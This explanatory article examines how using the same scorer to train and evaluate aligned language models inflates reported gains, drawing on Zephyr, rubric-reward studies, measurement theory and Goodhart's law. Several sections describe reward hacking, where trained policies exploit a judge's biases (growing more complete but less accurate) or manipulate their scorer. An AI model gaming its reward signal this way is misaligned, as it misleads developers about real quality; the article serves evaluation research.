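# Common method bias when the same scorer trains and evaluates an aligned model

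## How one scorer comes to train and grade the same model

Common method bias occurs when a researcher measures two things with the same instrument and mistakes agreement caused by the instrument for a relationship between the things measured. Psychologists know it mainly from questionnaires. Suppose employees rate both their manager and their own job performance on the same form. People who tend to give high ratings will give them to both, so the two ratings correlate even in a firm where good management does nothing for performance.

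Developers who align a language model often use the same scorer, or a closely related one, to train the model and to evaluate it. A scorer is anything that assigns a quality score or a preference to an answer, such as a group of people, a neural network fitted to people's choices, or another language model. Developers need one to make the model's answers more helpful, honest or harmless, and again to show that the model improved, and the one they already have is often the most convenient. The gain they report then combines, in unknown proportions, better answers and answers that happen to suit that scorer, so an unrelated evaluator might find a smaller gain.

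### From example answers to a trained policy

Pre-training on a large body of text produces a model that can continue a passage plausibly, which is a different skill from answering a question. Alignment usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of the next step. For the InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked alternative outputs. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that predicts how much the contractors would like the answer.

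Human raters are slow and expensive. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced them for part of the job and introduced AI feedback, which uses an AI model's preferences as the training signal. The researchers wrote about ten principles in ordinary language. A model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote each answer according to a principle. The researchers used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the better of each pair according to a principle. Those picks, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, trained the reward model.

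Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare the finished assistants instead of leaving the final grading to the model that had supplied the labels. The grading was still not fully separate from the training, because they told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and getting rid of evasive answers had been one of the aims of the training.

With a reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the policy near its starting point, since a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO,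 works directly on pairs consisting of a preferred answer $a$ and a rejected answer $b$ to the same prompt. Let $m(a) = \log \pi(a) - \log \pi_0(a)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer, and $m(b)$ the same amount for the rejected one. DPO minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[m(a) - m(b)]\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the policy assigns to an answer given the prompt, $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the starting model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The training scorer in DPO is whoever or whatever labelled the pairs beforehand.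 It does not run during training, and it is easy to forget by the time the results come in.

### Zephyr as an example

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) documents every stage of such a pipeline. Zephyr-7B is old, but it remains a convenient case because its makers used no human annotation and disclosed what they used instead.

They started from Mistral 7B, a small open model. For supervised fine-tuning, they filtered UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, down to about 200,000. The preferences came from UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various language models. GPT-4 had rated every answer for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest mean rating as the preferred one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They then trained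 the fine-tuned model on these pairs with DPO.

Tunstall and colleagues then chose which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to release. They compared different numbers of passes through the data on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions on which GPT-4 marks each answer from 1 to 10. The best result came from one pass of supervised fine-tuning and three of DPO, the recipe used for the final Zephyr. The model fitted its training preferences perfectly after just one pass of DPO, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but to the researchers' surprise, further passes did not hurt the benchmark scores. The extra passes may have made the answers better, or they may only have fitted the model more closely to GPT-4's preferences and so earned higher marks from GPT-4. MT-Bench scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

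The final model scored 7.34 on MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, it reached a win rate of 90.6%, the win rate being the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's output to the other's. So GPT-4 scored the preference data, the candidate checkpoints and both headline benchmarks, while its older relative wrote the example answers. Tunstall and colleagues called the use of GPT-4 as evaluator their main limitation, since it is "known to be biased towards models distilled from it". (To distil a model is to train it on another model's outputs or judgments.)

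The Zephyr paper also reports results on four multiple-choice tests, which need no judge. Zephyr beat the other 7-billion-parameter models in the comparison on all four. This is some evidence of real quality, but little evidence about the effect of preference training, because the results don't include Zephyr before DPO and multiple-choice tests don't directly measure conversational ability.

### The same overlap in newer pipelines

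Researchers have since moved towards rubrics, lists of criteria written for each prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate outputs. It rated each answer using the prompt's rubric, and the rating served as the reward. The same GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best rubric method beat a policy trained on the judge's direct 1-to-10 ratings by up to 31% in relative terms. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the advantage was up to 7%. The two figures come from different subjects and different training sets, so the difference between them may not be due to the judge.

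Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept this set-up in *Judging the Judges* but varied the judge that supplied the reward. They acknowledged that GPT-4o-mini was both one of their training judges and their HealthBench evaluator. To see whether this overlap mattered, they regraded the same saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from an unrelated family.

| Judge(s) used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini (%) | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash (%) | Change |
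|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | −5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | −3.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 | 32.18 | −2.50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95 | 29.00 | −1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | −1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 | 35.45 | −0.90 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | −0.66 |

Every score falls under GLM-5.3-Flash, so it is a somewhat stricter grader in general. The scores of the two policies trained by a single GPT judge fall furthest. The policy trained by GPT-4o-mini was level with the one trained by DeepSeek-V3.1 when GPT-4o-mini graded them, but it is more than two points behind when GLM-5.3-Flash does. But the score of the policy trained by DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini together barely changes. Using the same model to train and grade a policy can therefore inflate its score, but the overlap alone doesn't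 determine by how much.

Some recent work avoids the problem by design. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for instance, GPT-OSS-120B grades the trained policies and has no other role.

### What counts as the same scorer

The simplest overlap is when the same model fills both roles, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a related case, in which a language model writes the training answers and a judge grades the trained model. They listed three ways the writer and the judge can be related. They can be the same model. One can descend from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like the versions and sizes of GPT, with a similar architecture and largely the same pre-training data. Li and colleagues call the resulting inflation of grades preference leakage.

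The same three relations can hold between a training scorer and an evaluator. A developer who trains on GPT-4's preferences and grades with a small open judge that learned from GPT-4's ratings may still be using nearly the same scorer. Using two models from the same family may also matter a good deal. In the regrading by Liu and colleagues, the largest drop was for the policy trained with GPT-4o and graded by a smaller model from the same family, although one policy per judge is thin evidence.

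Two unrelated models can also share the same scoring instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained policy, while strong judges without it preferred the model from before training. The rubric rewarded the presence of particular content, and the policy's responses had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A panel of judges from three companies offers no protection against this if they all use the training rubric.

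Human raters can also supply both the training data and the evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated InstructGPT mainly with their own contractors, the group whose rankings had trained the reward model. As a check, they also used held-out contractors who had produced no training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is evidence against a bias peculiar to the original contractors, but it does not rule out one that both groups share, such as a preference for long answers.

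Choosing a checkpoint counts as training here. If a developer saves twenty versions of a model and releases the one that a judge scores highest, the judge has shaped the released model, even though its scores never changed the weights. Selection favours both good versions and versions the judge overrates. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or right next to the last checkpoint. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as training judge, however, the score on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, peaked at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. Anyone who had picked the checkpoint by the training judge's score would have released a model that did worse on HealthBench. An independent evaluator must therefore have had no part in training, data generation or checkpoint selection, and must not be related to a scorer that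 did.

### Common method bias and its neighbours

In alignment, common method bias is the error in an estimated gain that arises when training and evaluation share method variance, which is the part of the scores that comes from the instrument. It is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which is a change in the model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking as a policy learning to cater to the training judge's preferences. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines hacking as training that increases the bias.

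The simplest way to distinguish reward hacking from common method bias is to imagine replacing the evaluator with an independent one. This would remove the bias, but a hacked policy would still be hacked. Either can occur without the other. If an independent evaluator correctly gives a hacked policy a low score, there is hacking but no common method bias. If a developer fine-tunes a model on answers written by GPT-4 and then has GPT-4 grade it, the score may be inflated even though nobody optimised the model against a judge's score. In practice the two tend to occur together, because hacking produces the features that a related evaluator will overrate.

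Test-set contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data. Common method bias persists even when every question is new. Zephyr may have had both problems. Li and colleagues mention that UltraFeedback draws some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA is also one of the four multiple-choice tests that Tunstall and colleagues reported, so contamination may have compromised one of their checks that didn't use a judge.

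Finally, self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it wrote. GPT-4 did not write Zephyr's answers, so self-preference in the strict sense is absent there, though GPT-4 could well favour text that resembles its own. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that a judge may rate its own answers above those of other models because they are better, and that a simple comparison of scores can mistake this difference in quality for bias. The same difficulty arises with trained policies.

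A high score from a related judge also does not prove that a gain is fake. Mahmoud and colleagues describe real improvement and exploitation of a judge's errors as occurring together during training. A useful measure would be the retained share, which is the gain measured by an independent evaluator divided by the gain measured by the training scorer, on the same outputs and a comparable scale.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes close to measuring how much of a training gain remains when a different model grades it. With GPT-4o-mini as both training judge and grader, the HealthBench score rose from 25.7 to 33.9, a gain of 8.2 points. GLM-5.3-Flash gave the trained policy 30.8 but did not grade the untrained model. If its score for the untrained model had matched GPT-4o-mini's, the gain would be 5.1 points, or 62% of the original. If its score had been 0.7 to 2.5 points lower, as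 it was for the policies trained without any GPT judge, between about 70% and 93% of the gain would remain. Grading the untrained model with GLM-5.3-Flash would have provided the missing baseline.

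## What measurement theory predicts

The size of the retained share depends on what the scores consist of. Psychologists divide a score into the trait they want to measure, a method part that comes from the instrument and recurs with each use, and random error, which changes between uses. When an LLM judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, the trait is the quality of the answer. The method part might be a bonus for length or a confident tone, and the error is whatever would change if the judge graded the same answer again. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies this division to evaluating language models. One of its examples of a method effect is a judge that reverses its preference when two answers swap places in the prompt.

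### How a shared method changes a correlation

Put every measure on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and assume that trait, method and error are independent of one another. A measure $x$ is then

$$x = \sqrt{t_x}\,T_x + \sqrt{m_x}\,M_x + \sqrt{e_x}\,E_x$$

$T_x$, $M_x$ and $E_x$ each have variance 1, and $t_x$, $m_x$ and $e_x$ are the shares of variance that come from trait, method and error, so they add up to 1. To find the correlation with a second measure $y$, multiply the two expressions and take the average. Every product that involves an error averages out to zero, and so does every product of a trait and a method. This leaves

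$$r_{xy} = \rho_T\sqrt{t_x t_y} + \rho_M\sqrt{m_x m_y}$$

where $\rho_T$ is the true correlation between the traits and $\rho_M$ the correlation between the methods. Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues (2003), in *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research*, credit this formula to Cote and Buckley (1988).

In *Common Method Bias*, Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) estimate that, on average, 41% of the variance in a questionnaire measure comes from the trait and 24% from the method. Suppose that good management and job performance truly correlate at 0.5. If employees report both on the same form, the methods correlate at 1 and the observed correlation is 0.41 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.445. If the two measures come from unrelated methods, the second term is zero and the observed correlation is 0.205.

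The shared form more than doubles the correlation, but 0.445 is still below the true value of 0.5. Random error and unshared method variance lower the observed correlation, while shared method variance raises it. With these percentages and a single form, these effects cancel when the true correlation is about 0.41. Below that, the observed correlation is too high, and two unrelated traits would appear to correlate at 0.24. Above it, the observed correlation is too low, and two perfectly correlated traits would appear to correlate at only 0.65. *The biasing effect of common method variance* (2021) reports the same pattern, with more inflation at low true correlations and more dilution at high ones.

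Cote and Buckley used a different baseline, the correlation that would result if the method variance vanished but the random error stayed. In the example, each measure's variance would shrink from 1 to 0.76, and the correlation would be 0.205 / 0.76, or 0.27. Against this baseline, method effects inflate the correlation if the methods correlate at more than 0.27, deflate it if they correlate at less, and leave it unchanged at exactly 0.27. Some of the disagreement over whether shared methods inflate results may come from the choice of baseline, since the example's correlation of 0.445 is well above 0.27 but somewhat below 0.5.

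Two judges that grade the same answers measure the same trait, so $\rho_T$ is 1 and only the relation between their methods can vary. The correlation between their scores then determines how much of a gain in one judge's scores also appears in the other's.

### When the scorer also trains the model

Method variance in a survey stays fixed, since nothing in the study makes lenient employees more lenient. Training, however, changes a model's answers in whatever direction raises the score, and longer or more confident answers can raise it just as better ones can.

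The simplest case to calculate is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a scorer picks the one it rates highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied it alongside reinforcement learning. They considered a true score $X$ and an independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, and derived the true score to expect when the scorer reports a total of $s$:

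$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The highest-scoring answer's excess over the average splits between true score and noise in proportion to their variances. The same rule applies when the score is made up of quality, method and error. If these have means of zero and illustrative variances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total score has variance 1. With 16 answers and normally distributed scores, the highest score averages 1.77, of which 0.88 comes from quality, 0.53 from method and 0.35 from error.

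Now let other scorers grade the winning answers. In the table, all judges have the same variances, and the figures are rounded.

| Scorer of the winning answer | Quality | Method | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge, at the time of selection | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 1.77 |
| Training judge, scoring afresh | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Judge whose method part correlates 0.5 with the training judge's | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0 | 1.15 |
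| Independent evaluator | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |

The error disappears as soon as anyone scores the answers again, because it was luck. The method part does not, so a careful developer who regrades everything with the same judge will get a stable 1.41 and may take its stability for accuracy. An independent evaluator has quirks of its own, but they had no influence on the selection, so they average out. The retained share is 0.88 / 1.41, or 0.62. With $t$ for the quality variance and $m$ for the method variance, it is

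$$\frac{t}{t+m} = \frac{0.5}{0.5+0.3} = 0.625$$

The denominator has to be the fresh score. Dividing by the original 1.77 would give 0.5 and wrongly attribute the effect of luck to the judge's bias. If the judge were fully deterministic, it would return 1.77 again, and the quirks behind the last 0.35 would then count as method variance.

The best of 1,000 answers scores 3.24 on average, of which the training judge would confirm 2.59 and an independent evaluator 1.62. Stronger selection therefore widens the gap between them from 0.53 to 0.97, but the independent evaluator would still confirm 62.5% as much as the training judge.

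Reinforcement learning leads to the same ratio under the same assumptions. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$ and rescales. DPO has the same optimal policy. If scores are normal, this raises average quality by $0.5/\beta$ and the average method part by $0.3/\beta$. Real training stops short of this optimum, and the model may learn to write longer answers much sooner than more accurate ones. Quality's share of the gain would then start lower.

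The relevant variances are those among the answers a model might give to the same prompt. Suppose a strong model's answers differ less in quality, so that the quality variance is 0.25 instead of 0.5, while their style varies as much as before. The retained share would fall to 0.25 / 0.55, or 0.45, even with the same judge. This suggests that a judge adequate for training a weak model may be a poor one for training a strong model.

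### Evaluators that are only partly independent

The judge in the third row of the table makes the retained share look like 1.15 / 1.41, or 0.81. If its method part correlates at $r$ with the training judge's, the apparent share is

$$\frac{t + r\,m}{t+m}$$

which rises from the true value at $r=0$ to 1 at $r=1$. A developer who finds a share of 0.81 can't tell from that number whether a truly independent evaluator has confirmed most of the gain or a half-related one has confirmed part of it and shared part of the bias.

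Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, analyses what happens when the outside reference is biased. He models each judge's score as quality plus an error common to all the judges plus a residual. The reference, such as a set of human labels, can also contain some of the common error, though the usual practice is to assume that it contains none. He shows that if an analysis treats one biased reference as unbiased, it will wrongly find a second biased reference unbiased too. If every judge and every reference has the same bias to the same degree, no analysis of variances and correlations can distinguish that bias from quality. For example, if people and LLM judges overrate long answers equally, the retained share counts the effect of length as a real gain.

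Some evidence suggests that LLM judges share biases that people lack. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's own questionnaire answers, but human ratings did not. Response length, formatting and signs of enthusiasm did not explain the agreement. The judges' ratings of verbosity also correlated with response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human raters. Verbosity ratings should partly depend on length, so the 0.87 is not all bias. Adding more LLM judges to a panel would not remove a bias they all share.

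### Goodhart's law and falling quality

In the calculation so far, quality always rises with the score. The gain is smaller on the independent evaluator than on the training judge, but there is never a loss. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, the true score rose and then fell as optimisation continued, and they concluded that real scorers must violate the assumptions.

The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

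Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. The calculation above covers only the mildest, regressional Goodhart, in which the measure is an imperfect indicator of the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player available is rarely the best.

Gao and colleagues explained the other mechanisms with examples from reward models. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the measure worked. If longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, for example, the policy writes ever longer ones, past the point where length helps. In causal Goodhart, the policy optimises a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it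 informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy manipulates the scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and attributed the fall in the true score mainly to extremal Goodhart.

Mathematical work has identified two conditions under which quality can stop rising, or fall, as selection gets stricter. One is heavy-tailed error, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. When such a scorer gives an extreme score, the most likely explanation is one extreme error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options. They derived a rough rule for such cases. If score and quality have a correlation of $\rho$, selecting a smaller fraction than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ may be counterproductive.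 At a correlation of 0.99, this limit is the top 14%. Best-of-16 sampling selects about the top 6%, which requires a correlation of 0.998 under this rule. The judge in the worked example has a correlation of only 0.71 with quality, which does no harm as long as its errors are normally distributed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a similar divide for reinforcement learning with a penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. If it is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. They also found that the rewards two open reward models gave to random text and to text from a chat model looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. This is reassuring, but the reward models were small and old by current standards, and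 they noted that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. They also pointed out that a bounded reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main worry with an LLM judge that marks from 1 to 10.

The other condition is a trade-off, in which whatever pleases the scorer makes the answer worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, kept the normal distributions and let quality and the scorer's error be correlated. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, then selecting answers that score above a high threshold $s$ leads to an average quality of about

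$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;s$$

They assumed that $a$ is larger than $b$, which guarantees that quality rises. But the fraction is negative if $c$ is below $-a$, which is possible when the error varies more than quality does. With $a=0.3$, $b=0.5$ and $c=-0.35$, quality falls by half a point for every point the score rises. This requires a correlation of about −0.9 between quality and error, which seems extreme for ordinary answers. A heavily trained policy might come closer to that correlation, because it has already made the improvements that require no trade-off.

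Trade-offs are likely when a scorer doesn't measure something important. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward that omits some relevant features can do unlimited damage. If an answer is limited to 300 words and the rubric counts topics covered, each added topic leaves fewer words to explain the others. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies that fit this pattern, becoming more complete but less accurate and less concise.

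With independent normal parts, the retained share stays constant throughout training, so a share that falls from checkpoint to checkpoint is a sign of one of the more serious mechanisms. Low agreement between the judge and human raters on the trained policy's answers is weaker evidence, because it can also occur in the normal case. Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that in that case the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring answers shrinks towards zero even while average quality rises. They call this benign Goodhart.

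### Scale, win rates and small gains

The two gains in the retained share must be in comparable units. A one-point rise on a 10-point scale means little if the judge uses the whole scale, but a lot if it gives almost everything a 7 or an 8. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by shifting every reward model's scores so that the untrained policy averaged 0. They also set the variance of the gold-standard judge's scores to 1 and rescaled the other reward models so that the confidence implied by their scores matched the gold-standard judge's preferences as closely as possible.

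A common shortcut is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of that scorer's own scores, which shrinks the gain measured by a noisy evaluator. Suppose the independent evaluator in the worked example has an error variance of 0.7 instead of 0.2. The gain is still 0.88 on the original scale, but the standard deviation is now 1.22, so the standardised gain is 0.72 and the retained share appears to be 0.51 instead of 0.62. Individual human raters often disagree, so this shortcut can make a judge look more biased than it is. Averaging several ratings of each answer reduces the problem.

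Win rates need a different adjustment, because they can't exceed 100%. Suppose a trained model beats its untrained version in 90% of comparisons according to the training scorer and in 75% according to an independent evaluator. Two equal models would each win 50%, so the gains are 40 and 25 points, and the retained share is 0.62. With win rates of 99% and 95%, the same calculation gives 0.92, even though the trained model loses five times as many comparisons under the independent evaluator as under the training scorer.

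Reward models and DPO usually assume that the probability of a win is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the difference in quality between the two answers and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Solving for $d$ gives the log-odds of a win:

$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On the log-odds scale, win rates of 90% and 75% become 2.20 and 1.10, so the retained share is 0.50. For win rates of 99% and 95%, it is 0.64. The two methods agree near 50%, so the choice between them matters most for high win rates. If the opponent is a third model, the gain is the log-odds after training minus the log-odds before.

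Log-odds don't remove the effect of noise, however. An evaluator that agrees with the training scorer except in one comparison out of five, where it picks at random, would turn a win rate of 90% into 82%. The retained share would then appear to be 0.69 even though there is no bias. A developer can estimate this effect by having each evaluator judge the same pairs twice.

Ratios are also unreliable when gains are small. If each gain has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the retained share is about 0.04 for gains of 1.41 and 0.88. For gains a tenth as large, it is about 0.42, and the data could be compatible with a share anywhere from below 0 to above 1. This instability can appear suddenly. In Sunkavalli's simulations of his estimator, which also involves a division, moving one correlation from 0.98 to 0.99 brought the denominator close to zero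 and increased the spread of the estimates fifteenfold.

A report should give both scorers' gains, with their uncertainties, alongside the ratio between them. With several benchmarks, dividing one scorer's total gain by the other's is safer than averaging the separate ratios, because a single tiny denominator can dominate the average. It is also better not to trim ratios above 1 or below 0. They may reflect mismatched scales or noise, and a negative ratio can mean that training made the answers worse.

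### Whether a judge has a method variance of its own

The worked example treats the method variance of 0.3 as a fixed property of the judge. The psychologist Paul Spector has long objected to the same assumption about questionnaires. In *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006), he doubted that a method by itself inflates correlations to any significant degree, and he proposed dropping the term "common method variance" and studying the biases that arise from particular combinations of method and trait. Spector, Rosen and colleagues (2019) developed this into a theory in which each measured variable has its own mix of sources of method variance.

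*Method Variance*, a post on Spector's blog, describes three studies he conducted with Cheryl Gray and Chris Rosen on three work-stress questionnaires, which covered conflict with colleagues, organisational obstacles and workload. One possible source of bias, the tendency to assume that people cause harm on purpose, affected the answers about conflict but not those on the other two scales. None of the sources they examined seemed to affect the answers about workload. A single estimate of the method's bias would therefore have been wrong for at least one scale, even though the same people filled in similar forms.

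On this view, the correlation formula still works, but $m$ and $\rho_M$ need a separate estimate for every combination of scorer and trait. A judge's bias toward long answers may strongly affect its ratings of helpfulness but hardly affect its checks of a calculation. A retained share from medical questions is therefore weak evidence of the same judge's reliability on code. For the same reason, using one judge for training and evaluation may do little harm if different biases affect its scores on the two tasks.

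Spector's theory also covers biases that affect one measure and not the other, which *On the Folly of Introducing A (Time-Based UMV), While Designing for B* (2023) calls uncommon method variance. These biases lower the observed correlation, and the article warns that common corrections for shared method may understate true correlations by as much as 50%. An independent evaluator's own biases lower a standardised retained share in the same way. In the example of the noisy evaluator, the extra variance could equally come from a strong but irrelevant bias toward certain formatting.

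Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why the trait, method and error variances can't be estimated from the training judge's scores alone. He constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims it might contain. He chose which claims went into each answer, so he knew the correct verdict on every one. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers and gave usable verdicts for 180 of them. It got 4.7% of the individual verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a claim that was absent.

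Zhu computed three standard statistics that don't require knowing the correct verdicts, first on the judge's verdicts and then on the correct ones. KR-20 measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. The dependability index compares the answers' distances from the pass mark with and without measurement error. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often a pass or fail would match the answer's true standing if the ten items were a sample from a larger set. The table uses a pass mark of five items.

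| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| Actual accuracy of pass/fail decisions | 0.928 | 1 |

KR-20 is nearly the same for the judge and a perfect scorer, and the other two statistics are higher for the judge. According to Zhu, this happens because one judge with one prompt contributes no variation that can be attributed to it alone. If the judge scores all ten items of one answer too generously, the verdicts look the same as they would for a better answer. In the model's terms, the method part is counted as part of the trait, and it can even raise the apparent reliability.

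The statistics also depend heavily on how much the answers vary in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when they differed widely. The experiment used one judge and artificial answers, and it had too few questions to rule out a small real difference in KR-20. But the argument is based on the design and would apply to any judge. Zhu concludes that to learn about the judge itself, a researcher needs either correct answers to compare it with or some variation in the scoring, such as differently worded instructions.

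## Evidence from studies of people

For decades, psychologists have measured how much the correlation between two survey variables shrinks when the scoring changes, usually by having a second person rate one of them. These surveys are an imperfect guide to alignment because they involve no training. Education trials are a closer parallel. When the designers of a reading programme also write the test that evaluates it, their idea of good reading shapes both the lessons and the marks, much as a scorer's preferences can shape both a model's training and its evaluation.

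### One rater or two

The 24% method share in the earlier worked example is the average of seven analyses that Podsakoff and colleagues collected. The estimates range from 18% to 32%, and the share can also vary a lot within one study. In one of the studies, a manager, a superintendent and a research coordinator at each of 164 factories rated the factory's market performance. The method share was 4% for price but between 20% and 25% for product quality, image and features. This may be because price leaves less to the rater's judgment than image does.

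Podsakoff and colleagues studied how a shared rater affects a correlation by searching published meta-analyses for relationships measured both with one person rating both variables (same-source) and with different people rating each (different-source). They found 233 correlations in 59 meta-analyses, divided each same-source correlation by its different-source counterpart, and averaged the ratios, grouping them by whether each variable was something good, such as job satisfaction, or something bad, such as burnout. They did the same to compare variables measured at one time with variables measured at different times, using 236 correlations from 33 meta-analyses. The brackets in the table give the 20th and 80th percentiles.

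| Predictor and outcome | Same source ÷ different sources | Same time ÷ different times |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 1.65 (1.09–2.18) | 1.21 (1.08–1.65) |
| Positive predictor, negative outcome | 1.98 (0.78–2.81) | 0.94 (0.84–1.09) |
| Both negative | 1.61 (1.43–1.81) | 1.44 (0.79–1.47) |
| Negative predictor, positive outcome | 2.51 (1.01–3.48) | 1.22 (0.88–1.46) |

Podsakoff and colleagues present these ratios as percentages of inflation, which are easy to misread. Their 165% means the same-source correlation was 1.65 times the different-source one, or 65% larger. Roughly 40% to 62% of the correlation remained when a second person did half of the rating.

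The ratios vary widely around these averages. With a positive predictor and a negative outcome, a fifth of the ratios were 0.78 or lower, so in those cases the correlation was weaker when one person rated both variables. Ratios become erratic when the denominator is small, which may partly explain the high average in the last row.

Taking the two measurements at different times made less difference than changing the rater. Podsakoff and colleagues suggest that a delay lets moods pass and gives people time to forget their earlier answers, but may not change their general leniency or how they use a rating scale. In the studies they cite, waiting three weeks to a month reduced correlations appreciably, but waiting an hour did not.

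A second rater does not protect against biases that come from the form itself. Podsakoff and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of their own personality and their peers' ratings of them were equally susceptible to how socially desirable each question sounded. In another study they cite, the correlation between work stress and job satisfaction fell from 0.50 to 0.21 once the researchers controlled for positive and negative wording. The number of scale points can also matter. The estimated relationship between helpful behaviour at work and performance evaluations was 39% larger in studies that used the same number for both. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training rubric influenced the strong judges in a similar way.

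### The dispute over how much it matters

Some researchers think the problem is exaggerated. In *Method Variance as an Artifact in Self-Reported Affect and Perceptions at Work* (1987), Spector found little evidence that method variance biased common measures of attitudes and perceptions at work, at least for well-developed instruments. By 2006, he was calling it an urban legend that a shared method automatically inflates correlations.

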